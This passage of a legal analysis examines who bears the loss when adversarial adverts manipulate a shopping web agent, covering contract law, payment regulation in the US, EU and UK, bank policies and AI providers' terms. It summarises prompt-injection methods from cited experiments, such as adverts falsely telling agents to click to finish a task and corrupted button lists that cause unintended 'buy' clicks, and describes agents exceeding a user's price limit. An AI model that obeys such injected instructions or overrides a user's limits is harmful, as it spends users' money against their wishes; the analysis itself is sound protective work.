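B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the majority looked at what its programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, they asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of this. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. *Algorithmic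 Contracts* adds that the same reasoning applies to a programmer or user who later discovers that the other side may be mistaken and leaves the software running to exploit it. B2C2's programmer had done neither. He had set the fallback price to keep the software working when market data ran out.

An online shop's checkout is usually deterministic too, so a court following *Quoine* would ask what the people behind it knew. A merchant who writes an adversarial advert and sends agents to his own checkout has designed a system to exploit mistakes, which is close to what the majority had in mind. An honest shop has not done this, but if its staff noticed a rush of strange orders from agents that had all come through one advert, and kept accepting them, they might be in the position of someone who leaves the software running.

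The user in outcome A has a further problem, even against a dishonest merchant. Asia Law Network explains that the court in *Quoine* found the customers were mistaken about how the platform worked, and that this kind of mistake did not invalidate the trades. The user's mistake is similar. The page showed the correct price and the agent accepted it, but she was wrong about how her own agent would behave.

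The fifth judge, Lord Mance, would have allowed a court to set a contract aside where a fundamental mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. This test is more generous, but it still wouldn't help the user against an honest shop. Unlike a price 250 times the market rate, an order for $240 speakers isn't obviously a mistake, because plenty of people buy them on purpose.

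*Quoine* does not bind courts in the United States, the EU or the UK, and it concerned predictable software. If the merchant also uses an AI model to negotiate or accept orders, no programmer will have known exactly what the model would do. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind would then count, which *Quoine* did not settle.

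### Was there a misrepresentation?

Misrepresentation is a more promising argument than mistake, at least in outcome B. A person who enters a contract because of the other party's false statement can usually cancel it, and the merchant promised a waterproof speaker in the listing. The user could instead keep the contract in force and claim that the speaker was not as described, so being bound may help her in outcome B.

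The merchant might respond that the user never read the listing and so cannot have relied on it. To reject that argument, a court would have to treat what the agent read as if the user had read it. That seems fair, since the merchant treats the agent's click as the user's own, and a lie told to a human agent generally counts as a lie told to the principal. But the law of misrepresentation developed to deal with people who hold beliefs, and it is less clear what it means to deceive software.

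The user's case also depends on the method of attack. A bare command to buy something is not a statement of fact, so it is hard to call it a misrepresentation. But the most effective commands in the *AdInject* experiments falsely told the agent that it had to click the advert to finish its task. The method that Davidson and colleagues tested is harder to challenge, because the product listing is true and the falsehoods are on other websites. The user would need to find those pages and prove that the seller was behind them.

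In outcome A, the false statement may come from someone outside the contract, such as a marketer who earns a commission when the agent buys from an honest shop. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the user can cancel a contract induced by a third party's misrepresentation, unless the shop acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the deception, and has given something of value or materially relied on the deal. Shipping the speaker would normally meet the last condition. A user who notices the order within an hour may therefore have a better claim than one who notices it only when the parcel arrives.

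English law also generally protects the honest shop, unless the shop had notice of the misrepresentation or the marketer was acting as its agent. Whether a marketer working on commission is the shop's agent depends on their arrangement, which the user is unlikely to know.

### Proposed rules for unexpected purchases

Two international bodies have drafted rules specifically for automated contracts. The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The Model Law is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission has signalled that it may use the Model Law as a basis for EU rules.

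Article 7 attributes an automated system's action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed. If there is none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) lists factors that can help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A web agent's provider controls many of the settings, but the user starts the task and receives the speaker, so the purchase would probably be attributed to her.

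Article 8 is an optional exception, which countries can leave out. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

UNCITRAL's guide explicitly includes errors caused by third-party interference, so the article could apply to an adversarial advert. In outcome A, the user may satisfy the first condition, although this could get harder as more people learn that adverts can manipulate agents. The guide allows a court to consider what information she had about the system, but notes that she might not have understood it. If the shop was honest, she fails the second condition, because a $240 order gave it no reason to be suspicious.

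Article 8 is more useful in outcome B. The guide reports that the drafters, in their discussions, treated an action as unexpected if the party would not have made the contract had it known about the action from the start. Nobody would knowingly pay $95 for a worthless speaker, and a merchant who wrote the advert knows that. The user could therefore answer a merchant who argued that buying a $95 speaker was what the user expected. Unlike the mistake argument in *Quoine*, this argument does not require a mistake about the terms.

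The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, is more protective of consumers in its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* (May 2025). These are also proposals without legal force. Marie Jull Sørensen, who helped lead the project, presented them in the *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from what could reasonably be expected. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant is about to do, or opt out entirely.

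Outcome A looks like a clear case for Article 22, because a consumer can reasonably expect an assistant to keep to a stated price limit. Outcome B is less clear, since even a careful human shopper sometimes buys a bad speaker.

If the purchase in outcome A is not attributed to the consumer, an honest shop may lose a sale through no fault of its own. Sophia Tang of Wuhan University said at the webinar that the rules might be unfair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought some provisions might go too far and hold back innovation. The UNCITRAL rule protects the honest trader and leaves the user to recover her loss elsewhere, which is probably why governments would find it easier to adopt.

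### Cancelling within 14 days

According to Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, existing EU consumer law provides little guidance on who should bear the loss when prompt injection causes a purchase. However, under the Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys goods online from a business can normally withdraw from the contract within 14 days of delivery. The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 provide much the same right. The user does not have to show that an advert misdirected her agent, or even mention the agent.

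This largely solves outcome A for a user in Paris or London. She notifies the shop, sends the speaker back and receives the price plus the standard delivery charge. She may have to pay return postage, and the shop can reduce the refund if she used the speaker more than she needed to inspect it. She can also withdraw in outcome B, but a dishonest merchant may ignore the request or disappear. She will then probably have to turn to her card issuer.

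The exceptions cover several things that people might well ask an agent to buy, including custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, sealed software that the buyer has opened, and hotel rooms or event tickets for particular dates. Air tickets are outside the withdrawal rules entirely. The traveller in Wagman's example of the botched holiday therefore could not use the right of withdrawal to cancel the flights or the hotel.

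For downloads and streaming, consumers lose the right to cancel once the service starts, provided they agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that they would lose that right. Shops commonly collect this agreement with a tick box, which an agent could tick without telling anyone.

Busch raises a similar question about paying. An EU trader must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, typically by clicking a suitably labelled button, and the consumer is not bound if the trader fails to do this. It is unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement or a human has to. If a human has to, many purchases by web agents would not bind the user, whether or not an advert was involved. A court may hesitate to release the user if the shop labelled its button correctly and could not tell whether a human or an agent clicked it.

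US law gives buyers no general right to withdraw from an online purchase. The federal cooling-off rule covers door-to-door sales and some similar transactions, but not internet shopping. The shop's own returns policy may help an American user in outcome A more than any argument about authority or mistake.

### Can the shop's terms settle the matter?

Retailers can try to avoid these arguments by stating in their terms whether the customer is bound. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reported that customers of the American retailer Target would be responsible for an AI assistant's purchases even if it made mistakes. The wording of Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), last updated on March 22, is more qualified.

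The section applies only to agents that both the customer and Target have approved, and it prohibits all others. It treats actions within the customer's approved permissions as authorised by the customer. A later sentence is broader and treats any purchase by an agent the customer has authorised as authorised too, without mentioning the permissions. But in a dispute, Target undertakes to consider the permissions in effect at the time, the evidence of authorisation and the applicable law. The customer must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything outside its permissions.

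If outcome A happened at Target, the answer would depend largely on where the user had set her $100 limit. If she had entered it as one of the agent's permissions, the purchase would fall outside them and she would have a good argument under Target's terms. If she had only mentioned it when describing the task, Target could argue that she had given the agent permission to place orders and that it had placed one. In outcome B, the purchase would almost certainly count as authorised.

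If she instead used an agent that Target had not approved, the section on agents would not apply to the purchase, though she would have broken the ban on unapproved agents. Target could still point to a general clause that makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Maarec and Brooks consider it an open question whether a shop's terms bind a customer when an agent made the purchase and no human clicked "I agree". That doubt is weaker for a customer who accepted the terms herself when she opened her account.

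When the retailer is honest, a term like this probably changes less than the headlines suggested, because the user would usually be bound anyway. The term mainly makes it harder for her to argue that the agent's click was not her act. It would matter more in a country that enacted the UNCITRAL Model Law, because Article 7 gives priority to the parties' agreed procedure and Article 8 applies only if they have not agreed otherwise.

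Such a term has limits. It binds only the shop and its customer, so it does not determine whether the payment was authorised as far as her bank is concerned. American courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, and a merchant who deceived the agent could not expect to rely on this one. Under UETA, the parties also cannot contract out of section 10's protection for human errors. In the EU and the UK, a shop cannot use its terms to remove the right to withdraw, and courts can disregard standard terms that are unfair to consumers.

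American courts may rarely test Target's wording, however, because the same terms require individual arbitration for most disputes and rule out class actions.

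## Can the user get the money back from a bank or card issuer?

A user who is bound by a purchase may still be able to get her money back from her issuer, because protection under payment law depends instead on whether she authorised the payment. If she didn't, the law usually caps her loss at $50 in the United States, €50 in the EU and £35 in the UK, and the issuer refunds the rest. These caps don't apply to payments she authorised, even if an advert misled her agent.

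American law probably treats both speaker purchases as authorised. If so, the user has little claim on her issuer in outcome A, where she received a good speaker for $240. In outcome B, she may still recover the $95 she paid for a nearly worthless speaker by disputing its quality. Courts do not seem to have applied these rules to a misdirected web agent yet. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services lawyers think payments by agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

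### Debit cards and bank accounts in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, and Regulation E contains the detailed rules. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

An exclusion removes much of this protection from people who delegate. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person could no longer use it. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who lets a family member or co-worker make transfers is fully liable even if that person exceeds the permission given.

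The user in outcome A will find it hard to avoid the exclusion. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent cannot be the person who initiated the payment. If the agent is only the user's tool, she initiated the payment herself. If the agent provider initiated it for her, she had given the provider her card, so her claim fails in both cases. She also received a speaker, which is a benefit unless she sends it back.

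If a court nevertheless found the payment unauthorised, her loss *L* would depend on how quickly she told the bank. Regulation E counts from the day she learns that her card or other means of access has been lost or stolen, which does not fit a misdirected agent very well:

Reported within two business days: *L* = min($50, *T*₁)

Reported later: *L* = min($500, min($50, *T*₁) + *T*₂)

*T*₁ is the total of unauthorised transfers up to the end of those two business days. *T*₂ is the total of later transfers that the bank can show an earlier report would have prevented. For a single $240 purchase, *T*₂ is zero, so the user loses at most $50 and the bank returns $190. If the agent bought two more speakers after the two days, and a prompt report would have stopped those purchases, she could lose $500 of the $720. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending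 the statement that shows it, the $500 limit no longer applies to later transfers.

A consumer's carelessness does not raise her liability, even if she wrote her PIN on the card, and the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. These two protections don't help much here, because the user would readily admit that she gave her agent the card.

For some domestic transfers, Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* gives customers 60 days from the first statement showing an error to report it. The bank then has 10 business days to decide, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount.

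An agent provider could also come under Regulation E if it offers its own means of payment. A company that issues a card or other means of access to an account at a bank with which it has no agreement generally takes on most of a bank's duties under the regulation. The provider would still owe refunds only for payments that count as unauthorised.

### Credit cards in the United States

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cap a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, and the card networks' own policies usually reduce this to zero. The definition of unauthorised use differs slightly from the one for debit cards. It covers use by someone who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit.

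The word "apparent" was important in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a federal appeals court case. PHH leased a jet to a company and issued it a fuel card. The company let a pilot use the card, but only for non-charter flights. He charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights. The court held that the company had to pay because handing over the card gave the pilot apparent authority to buy fuel, and the fuel sellers had no way of knowing about the restriction.

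The user in outcome A is in much the same position as that company, so she would owe the full $240 if a court followed *Towers*. In outcome B, the issuer would not need to rely on apparent authority, because the agent probably had actual authority.

### Does tricking the agent count as tricking the user?

The user's best argument starts from the commentary on Regulation E, which treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiates it obtained the card or code from the consumer through fraud or robbery. In 2021, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this rule to callers who pretend to be from a customer's bank and talk her into revealing her login details. The exclusion for people the consumer gave access to does not apply, because the caller got that access by fraud.

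The user can argue that the advertiser behind an adversarial advert used deceit to get the benefit of her card, and that it shouldn't matter whether he deceived her or her agent.

Her bank would reply that the advertiser never had the card, whereas the caller in the CFPB's example takes the login details and makes the transfer himself. American law gives much less protection to a customer who is tricked into sending the money herself, because nobody "other than the consumer" initiated the transfer. This is why people who fall for scams on payment apps such as Zelle often have no legal right to a refund. An agent that pays at a checkout seems closer to the customer who sends the money than to the one who gives away her password.

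Suppose a person takes the agent's place. The user lends her debit card to her adult son, tells him the PIN and asks him to buy a speaker. If a stranger tricks him into handing over the card and PIN and then empties the account at a cash machine, the withdrawal is almost certainly unauthorised, so the law protects her. If the stranger instead persuades the son to buy a $240 speaker, the son has initiated the payment with a card his mother gave him, so the exclusion applies and the law does not protect her.

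By the same reasoning, the argument should succeed if an advert gets the agent to reveal the user's card number and a thief then uses it to buy things. It probably fails in outcomes A and B, where the agent made the payment.

The attacks that Choi and colleagues tested, which make an agent confuse one button with another, are harder to classify. An agent trying to close a pop-up might click "buy" instead because an attacker had corrupted its list of buttons. The user could plausibly argue that the attacker initiated the payment, since the agent never chose to buy anything. The bank could still reply that the order came from the agent the user had trusted with her card.

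The argument is somewhat stronger for credit cards. The commentary on Regulation Z covers people who obtained the card through fraud and people who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, so the advertiser need not have had the card. The user would still have to persuade a court that the advertiser, not her agent, initiated the purchase, and she would also have to address *Towers*.

A court applying the present rule may well think that a user should not gain a right to a refund by delegating a purchase that she would have had to pay for if she had made it herself. In the DECEPTICON experiments, deceptive designs led agents to a bad outcome more than twice as often as they did humans. That is a reasonable argument for treating agents differently from people, but it is mainly an argument for changing the rule.

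### When the goods arrive as ordered

A user who authorised the payment can still dispute what she received, but her rights depend heavily on whether she used a credit or debit card. Panellists discussed this difference at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, as the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

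Credit card customers can dispute "billing errors" under Regulation Z, including charges for goods they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. They must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and they do not have to pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The rule covers delivery of the wrong item, but not complaints about the quality of goods the customer has accepted.

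In outcome A, the shop sent what the agent ordered. The user might return the parcel unopened and argue that she never accepted the speaker, but the shop can reply that she had no right to refuse it. In outcome B, the issuer might treat the useless speaker as a different product from the one listed, which is a billing error, or merely as a bad product, which is not.

Another part of Regulation Z is more useful in outcome B. If a cardholder has first tried to settle the matter with the merchant, she can generally raise the same claims against the issuer that she has against the merchant. The purchase must have cost more than $50 and have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where an online purchase takes place, so the parties may dispute whether it meets the location requirement. She can withhold only what she still owes on the purchase, so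 she loses this right once she has paid off the $95.

Debit card customers have no equivalent right, because Regulation E covers faulty transfers, not faulty goods. The table shows how much the user would lose under the two American regimes, before any chargeback or refund from the shop.

| Purchase | If the payment was authorised | If it was unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| A, debit card, $240 | $240 | Up to $50 |
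| A, credit card, $240 | $240 | Up to $50 |
| B, debit card, $95 | $95 | Up to $50 |
| B, credit card, $95 | Nothing if her claim about the speaker succeeds, otherwise $95 | Up to $50 |

The user may still be able to recover the money through a chargeback, which the card networks allow for both debit and credit cards. The issuer reclaims the money from the merchant's bank for a listed reason, such as fraud, goods that never arrived or did not match their description, or a refund that the merchant owed but did not pay. The cardholder often has about 120 days to start the process.

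Outcome B fits this list well, since the listing promised a waterproof speaker. The merchant can contest the chargeback, but the dispute would be about whether the speaker matched its listing, so nobody would have to decide whether an advert misdirected the agent. Outcome A does not fit, because the shop charged the price on the page and delivered the right product.

If the user in outcome A reports the $240 as fraud and says that she never placed the order, her claim could easily backfire. Visa's rules allow a merchant to answer some fraud claims with evidence of earlier undisputed purchases that match the customer's account, address or device. *Your AI can shop for you*, a report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, predicted that customers who deny making a purchase will soon have to tell the issuer whether their AI made it.

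In outcome A, a better option for a user in the EU or the UK is to withdraw from the contract within the 14 days described in the previous section and send the speaker back. If the shop then keeps her money, she can ask for a chargeback on the grounds that she is owed a refund, regardless of who authorised the purchase.

### The European Union

The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has governed most electronic payments in the EU since 2018. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with her bank. If she did not, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, and can make her bear at most €50 of the loss. But she bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent in protecting her card or login details.

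PSD2 has no express exclusion like the American one for people to whom the customer gave access. The user therefore has more room to argue that she consented to a purchase of up to €100, not one of €240. The bank would probably respond that she agreed to pay whenever someone entered her card details correctly, and that she gave the agent those details for this purpose. The outcome may then depend on national rules on authority.

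Whether the user can get a refund will depend largely on whether she approved the payment at the checkout. For online payments, PSD2 generally requires banks to identify the customer in two independent ways, for example with her phone and her fingerprint. The check must be tied to the amount and recipient, so she may see a request on her phone to pay €240 to a named shop. If she approves it, she has authorised the payment, even if she barely looked at the screen.

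Banks can skip this check for some small or low-risk payments, and the payment for either speaker might qualify. If the bank did not require the check and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the customer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. But if she let the agent read her security codes and complete the check itself, the bank could accuse her of gross negligence.

PSD2 also provides a refund for some payments that the customer did authorise. It applies to payments initiated through the merchant, such as card payments, if the authorisation did not state an exact amount and the final sum was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. Hotel and car hire bills are typical examples. The user in outcome A could argue that she gave her authorisation when she instructed the agent, and that she set a maximum but no exact price. The bank would say that she authorised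 the payment at the checkout, where the price was exactly €240. The bank's reading seems more natural, because the bank never received her instruction to the agent.

In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU reached a political agreement on the Payment Services Regulation, which will replace PSD2. It will apply only after a transition period, so PSD2 still covers purchases made in December 2026. One of the main changes is a right to a refund for customers who approve a payment because a fraudster pretended to be their bank, provided they report the fraud promptly. An advert for a speaker does not usually impersonate a bank, so this right would not help the user in outcome A or B.

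### The United Kingdom

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are based on PSD2 and work in much the same way, except that the customer bears at most £35 of an unauthorised payment. Many of the same arguments about consent and gross negligence would arise.

In a related case, *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK plc* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded Mrs Philipp to transfer £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should have refused to carry out her instructions. The Supreme Court disagreed, because she had given the instructions herself and they were valid even though the fraudsters had lied to her about what the payments were for.

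The court distinguished this from a case in which a customer's agent tries to defraud the customer. If the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the agent, it must make inquiries before it pays and cannot rely on the agent's apparent authority. A court could conceivably extend this rule to a web agent that has been manipulated into acting against its user. But the rule applies only if the bank has grounds for suspicion, and a £240 order from an ordinary audio shop would not provide them.

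British credit card customers can claim against the issuer under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 if the merchant broke the contract or misrepresented the goods. The issuer is liable alongside the merchant for items priced at more than £100 and up to £30,000.

If the speakers cost the same number of pounds as dollars, section 75 doesn't help in either outcome. The £240 speaker is expensive enough to qualify, but the shop did nothing wrong. Section 75 doesn't cover the £95 speaker because the price is too low, even though the seller did a lot wrong. A dishonest seller who knew the rule could keep his prices just under £100, although the buyer could still try a chargeback.

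Unlike the United States, the UK also requires banks to reimburse many people who are tricked into sending money to a scammer themselves. Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator's rules have covered bank transfers made through Faster Payments, the UK's main instant transfer system, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

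These rules do not cover card payments, so they matter only if the agent pays by bank transfer. They would not help in outcome A, because the shop is honest and the user paid the shop the agent meant to pay. In outcome B, the seller may have committed a scam if he never intended to supply a waterproof speaker. But the rules' definition of a scam refers to deceiving the consumer, so the user would again have to argue that deceiving her agent is enough. Banks may also deduct up to £100 from a claim, which could reduce a £95 refund to nothing.

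### What banks are doing about agents

While the law remains unclear, several large American banks have limited what agents can do or put more of the risk on customers. In October, Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi did not allow third-party agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in its online banking. Customers could still give some outside services read-only access. Bank of America said that it would keep its restrictions until it had worked out who was liable for payments authorised by AI, and that a human should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase planned to keep outside agents away from its systems until it had finished its own protective tools.

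The banks also have another motive for the restrictions, because an agent can move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more interest. According to a report that Albu cites, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year. So the restrictions are only weak evidence of how much fraud the banks expect. Blocking access to accounts also does not prevent the speaker purchases, because the agent uses a card at a shop and never visits the bank's website.

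JPMorgan has blocked purchases by agents whose users have given them a card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents were already shopping with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The payments company Stripe gets agents' purchases through with a one-time virtual card, but merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

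A virtual card could also complicate refunds. If an intermediary pays the shop with a card it holds, the user's issuer may see only a payment to the intermediary. The user might then have to ask the intermediary to start a chargeback against the shop, and her rights would depend on the intermediary's terms.

Citi changed its terms in November, and its online user agreement now warns customers against using outside AI agents on its website and app (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). If a customer gives an outside agent access to her account, Citi treats everything the agent does as her own act and holds her responsible even if somebody hacks the agent (송, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, Wikitree, 2026). PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms, and changes at Wells Fargo were due to take effect on November 24. *JPMorgan, Citi,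 Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described similar warnings from those three banks.

US law may limit the effect of these terms. Under Regulation E, a bank's agreement with a customer cannot raise the customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer above the legal caps, and the Truth in Lending Act has a similar rule for credit cards. If a hacker steals login details from an agent and empties the account, the user has a good argument that the transfer is unauthorised and that Citi's term cannot change this. The terms would make little difference in outcomes A and B, because those payments probably count as authorised anyway.

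Many customers already break their banks' rules by using agents. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October that large banks were detecting unvetted agents in customers' accounts, often because customers had shared their login details. In the United States, breaking the bank's rules does not by itself raise the cap on a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers. It is riskier in the EU and the UK, where a bank could cite it as evidence of gross negligence.

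Banks have also tried to influence the standards for agent payments. In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published principles for shopping by agents. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, noted that payment and technology companies were already pressing ahead with the technology. KSL described the banks' message to consumers as a warning to be careful about the permissions they give. The banks said that if a user authorised an AI to make purchases and it misunderstood her, she might have to pay the charges.

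An earlier paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, was more open about the legal uncertainty. It drew on a two-day meeting in autumn 2025 with banks, technology companies, merchants, consumer advocates and regulators. According to *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments*, the paper discussed possible gaps in how the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the Truth in Lending Act apply to payments that agents initiate, but did not call for immediate new regulation.

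There appears to be no American guidance yet on whether a misdirected agent's payment is authorised. Albu reported that officials privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but thought the law might need clarifying. PYMNTS reported in *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) that regulators were also looking at the banks' terms by early December. California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to its *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

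A finding against the banks might protect customers whose agents are hacked, but it would not necessarily make the $240 payment unauthorised. The issuer would still see an ordinary purchase and have no record of the $100 limit. At the Clearing House conference, panellists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to software, which is one purpose of the signed mandates covered in a later section. An enforcement attorney from New York argued instead that the AI provider should bear the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

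## When is the company that provides the agent liable?

A user who cannot get her money back from the merchant or her card issuer may try to recover it from the agent provider. This is hard in the United States, because providers' terms make users responsible for what their agents buy, and courts enforce most such terms. Consumers in the EU and the UK have better prospects, because the law there sets a minimum standard that a provider's terms cannot remove. The EU's new product liability rules apply from December 2026, but they probably don't cover any of the three outcomes in the speaker example.

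No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a provider must compensate the user of a misdirected agent. The best-known lawsuit about a shopping agent concerns access to a website. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon sued to stop the AI company Perplexity's browser agent from making purchases on Amazon's site. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked the agent in March 2026 because it had the users' permission but not Amazon's. By June the case had reached a federal appeals court.

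### What providers promise American users

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions an agent takes, the content it shares and the transactions it makes on their behalf. Users must also set appropriate limits, review what the agent does, monitor their accounts and promptly raise any payment errors with their bank or payment provider. In outcome A, where the agent paid $240 despite a $100 limit, the user could have to raise the error with a bank that owes her nothing.

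Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for everything its model Claude does for them. Anthropic warns that these actions may not "operate as you intended" and tells users to check their accuracy independently, which is difficult once the agent has bought something. Google tells users of its web agent that they are responsible for "mistakes and unexpected results like purchases" in the help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

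The American terms also limit what a provider would have to pay. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) offer the service "as is" and cap the company's liability at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic excludes liability even for direct losses and, in case that exclusion fails, sets a cap of $100 or six months' fees. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, OpenAI's cap would be $240 and Anthropic's would be $120.

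OpenAI's cap would therefore cover the full price of either speaker but less than half the cost of a ruined $5,000 holiday. The bigger problem for the user is that OpenAI promises so little that its agent can follow an advert's instructions without the company breaching its contract.

She might have a stronger claim if she relied on a specific statement Google made outside the terms. Google states without qualification that Gemini "restricts its activity to the websites and actions relevant to your task". An agent that gives an advertiser the user's phone number, as in outcome C, does not seem to fit that description. But Google also warns that Gemini may share personal information with websites and that its safeguards do not guarantee protection. Google is more cautious about payments, saying only that Gemini "may ask" the user to take over.

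American courts can also refuse to enforce unconscionable terms. California law, which governs OpenAI's US terms, does not let a company exclude liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and generally not for gross negligence, but an ordinary design mistake does not fall into any of these categories.

The user could try to avoid the problem by arguing that the provider is her legal agent, which Stern and Greenwood consider possible. A legal agent who disregards the principal's instructions normally has to make good the loss, so this would give her a strong claim in outcome A. The provider would reply that it only supplied a tool. A court let discrimination claims against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that its screening software acted as an agent of the employers using it. That supports treating a software company as an agent, but the people suing were not Workday's customers,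 so the ruling doesn't establish what the company owed those customers.

OpenAI requires individual arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days, but it allows claims in small claims courts, which suit a dispute over $240. Its ban on class actions matters more if one advert misdirects thousands of agents, because few people will sue separately over $95.

Some agent providers rent their model from another company. Stern and Greenwood found that many model developers' terms put much of the liability on the company that builds the agent, sometimes without a cap. These contracts don't bind the user, but they could make a small provider pay for a model failure the provider had little power to fix.

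### Stronger contract rights in Europe

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, are more generous to users. OpenAI promises to provide its services with "reasonable skill and care" and lets users sue in their local courts. It accepts responsibility for losses it causes by breaching the terms, and for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted them. It does not accept responsibility for events beyond its reasonable control.

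A provider that warns users about unwanted purchases will struggle to argue that such purchases were unforeseeable. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had no control over the advert, but it had some control over how its agent responded.

The European contract also contains the clause making users responsible for their agents' transactions. European courts generally interpret ambiguous consumer terms in the consumer's favour. They could read this clause as requiring the user to pay the shop but leaving her free to claim the loss from OpenAI.

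If the clause does put the whole loss on her, it may be unfair. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, offered EU consumers in November 2025. None of the services assured quality, even to paying customers, and all made users responsible for the output of a model they could not inspect or control. Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms may well be unfair. Their study covered AI services generally, but the argument seems stronger for an agent that follows instructions its user cannot see.

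The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 also sets a minimum standard, under which a digital service must have the qualities, including security, that consumers can reasonably expect. A provider can offer less only if it tells the consumer about the specific shortcoming and she expressly and separately accepts it. A general warning on a help page is unlikely to be enough. The directive's remedies are a corrected service, a lower price or an end to the contract, so the user may get back part of her subscription fee. Whether she can also recover the cost of the speaker depends on national contract law. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill, a duty they cannot exclude by contract.

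Outcome A is the clearest breach, as it is under the European Law Institute's proposed rules, and outcome B is again less certain. Outcome C raises an obvious question about security.

However, the user in outcome A may not have lost much. She has a speaker worth $240, and a court would expect her to return or resell it if she reasonably could. A consumer in Paris or London can usually send it back within 14 days, and would then have a claim for the return postage. An American who bought from a shop that refuses returns may have lost more, and has weaker rights against the provider.

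### Was the provider careless?

Negligence is a claim for carelessness that does not require a broken promise. The user must show that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

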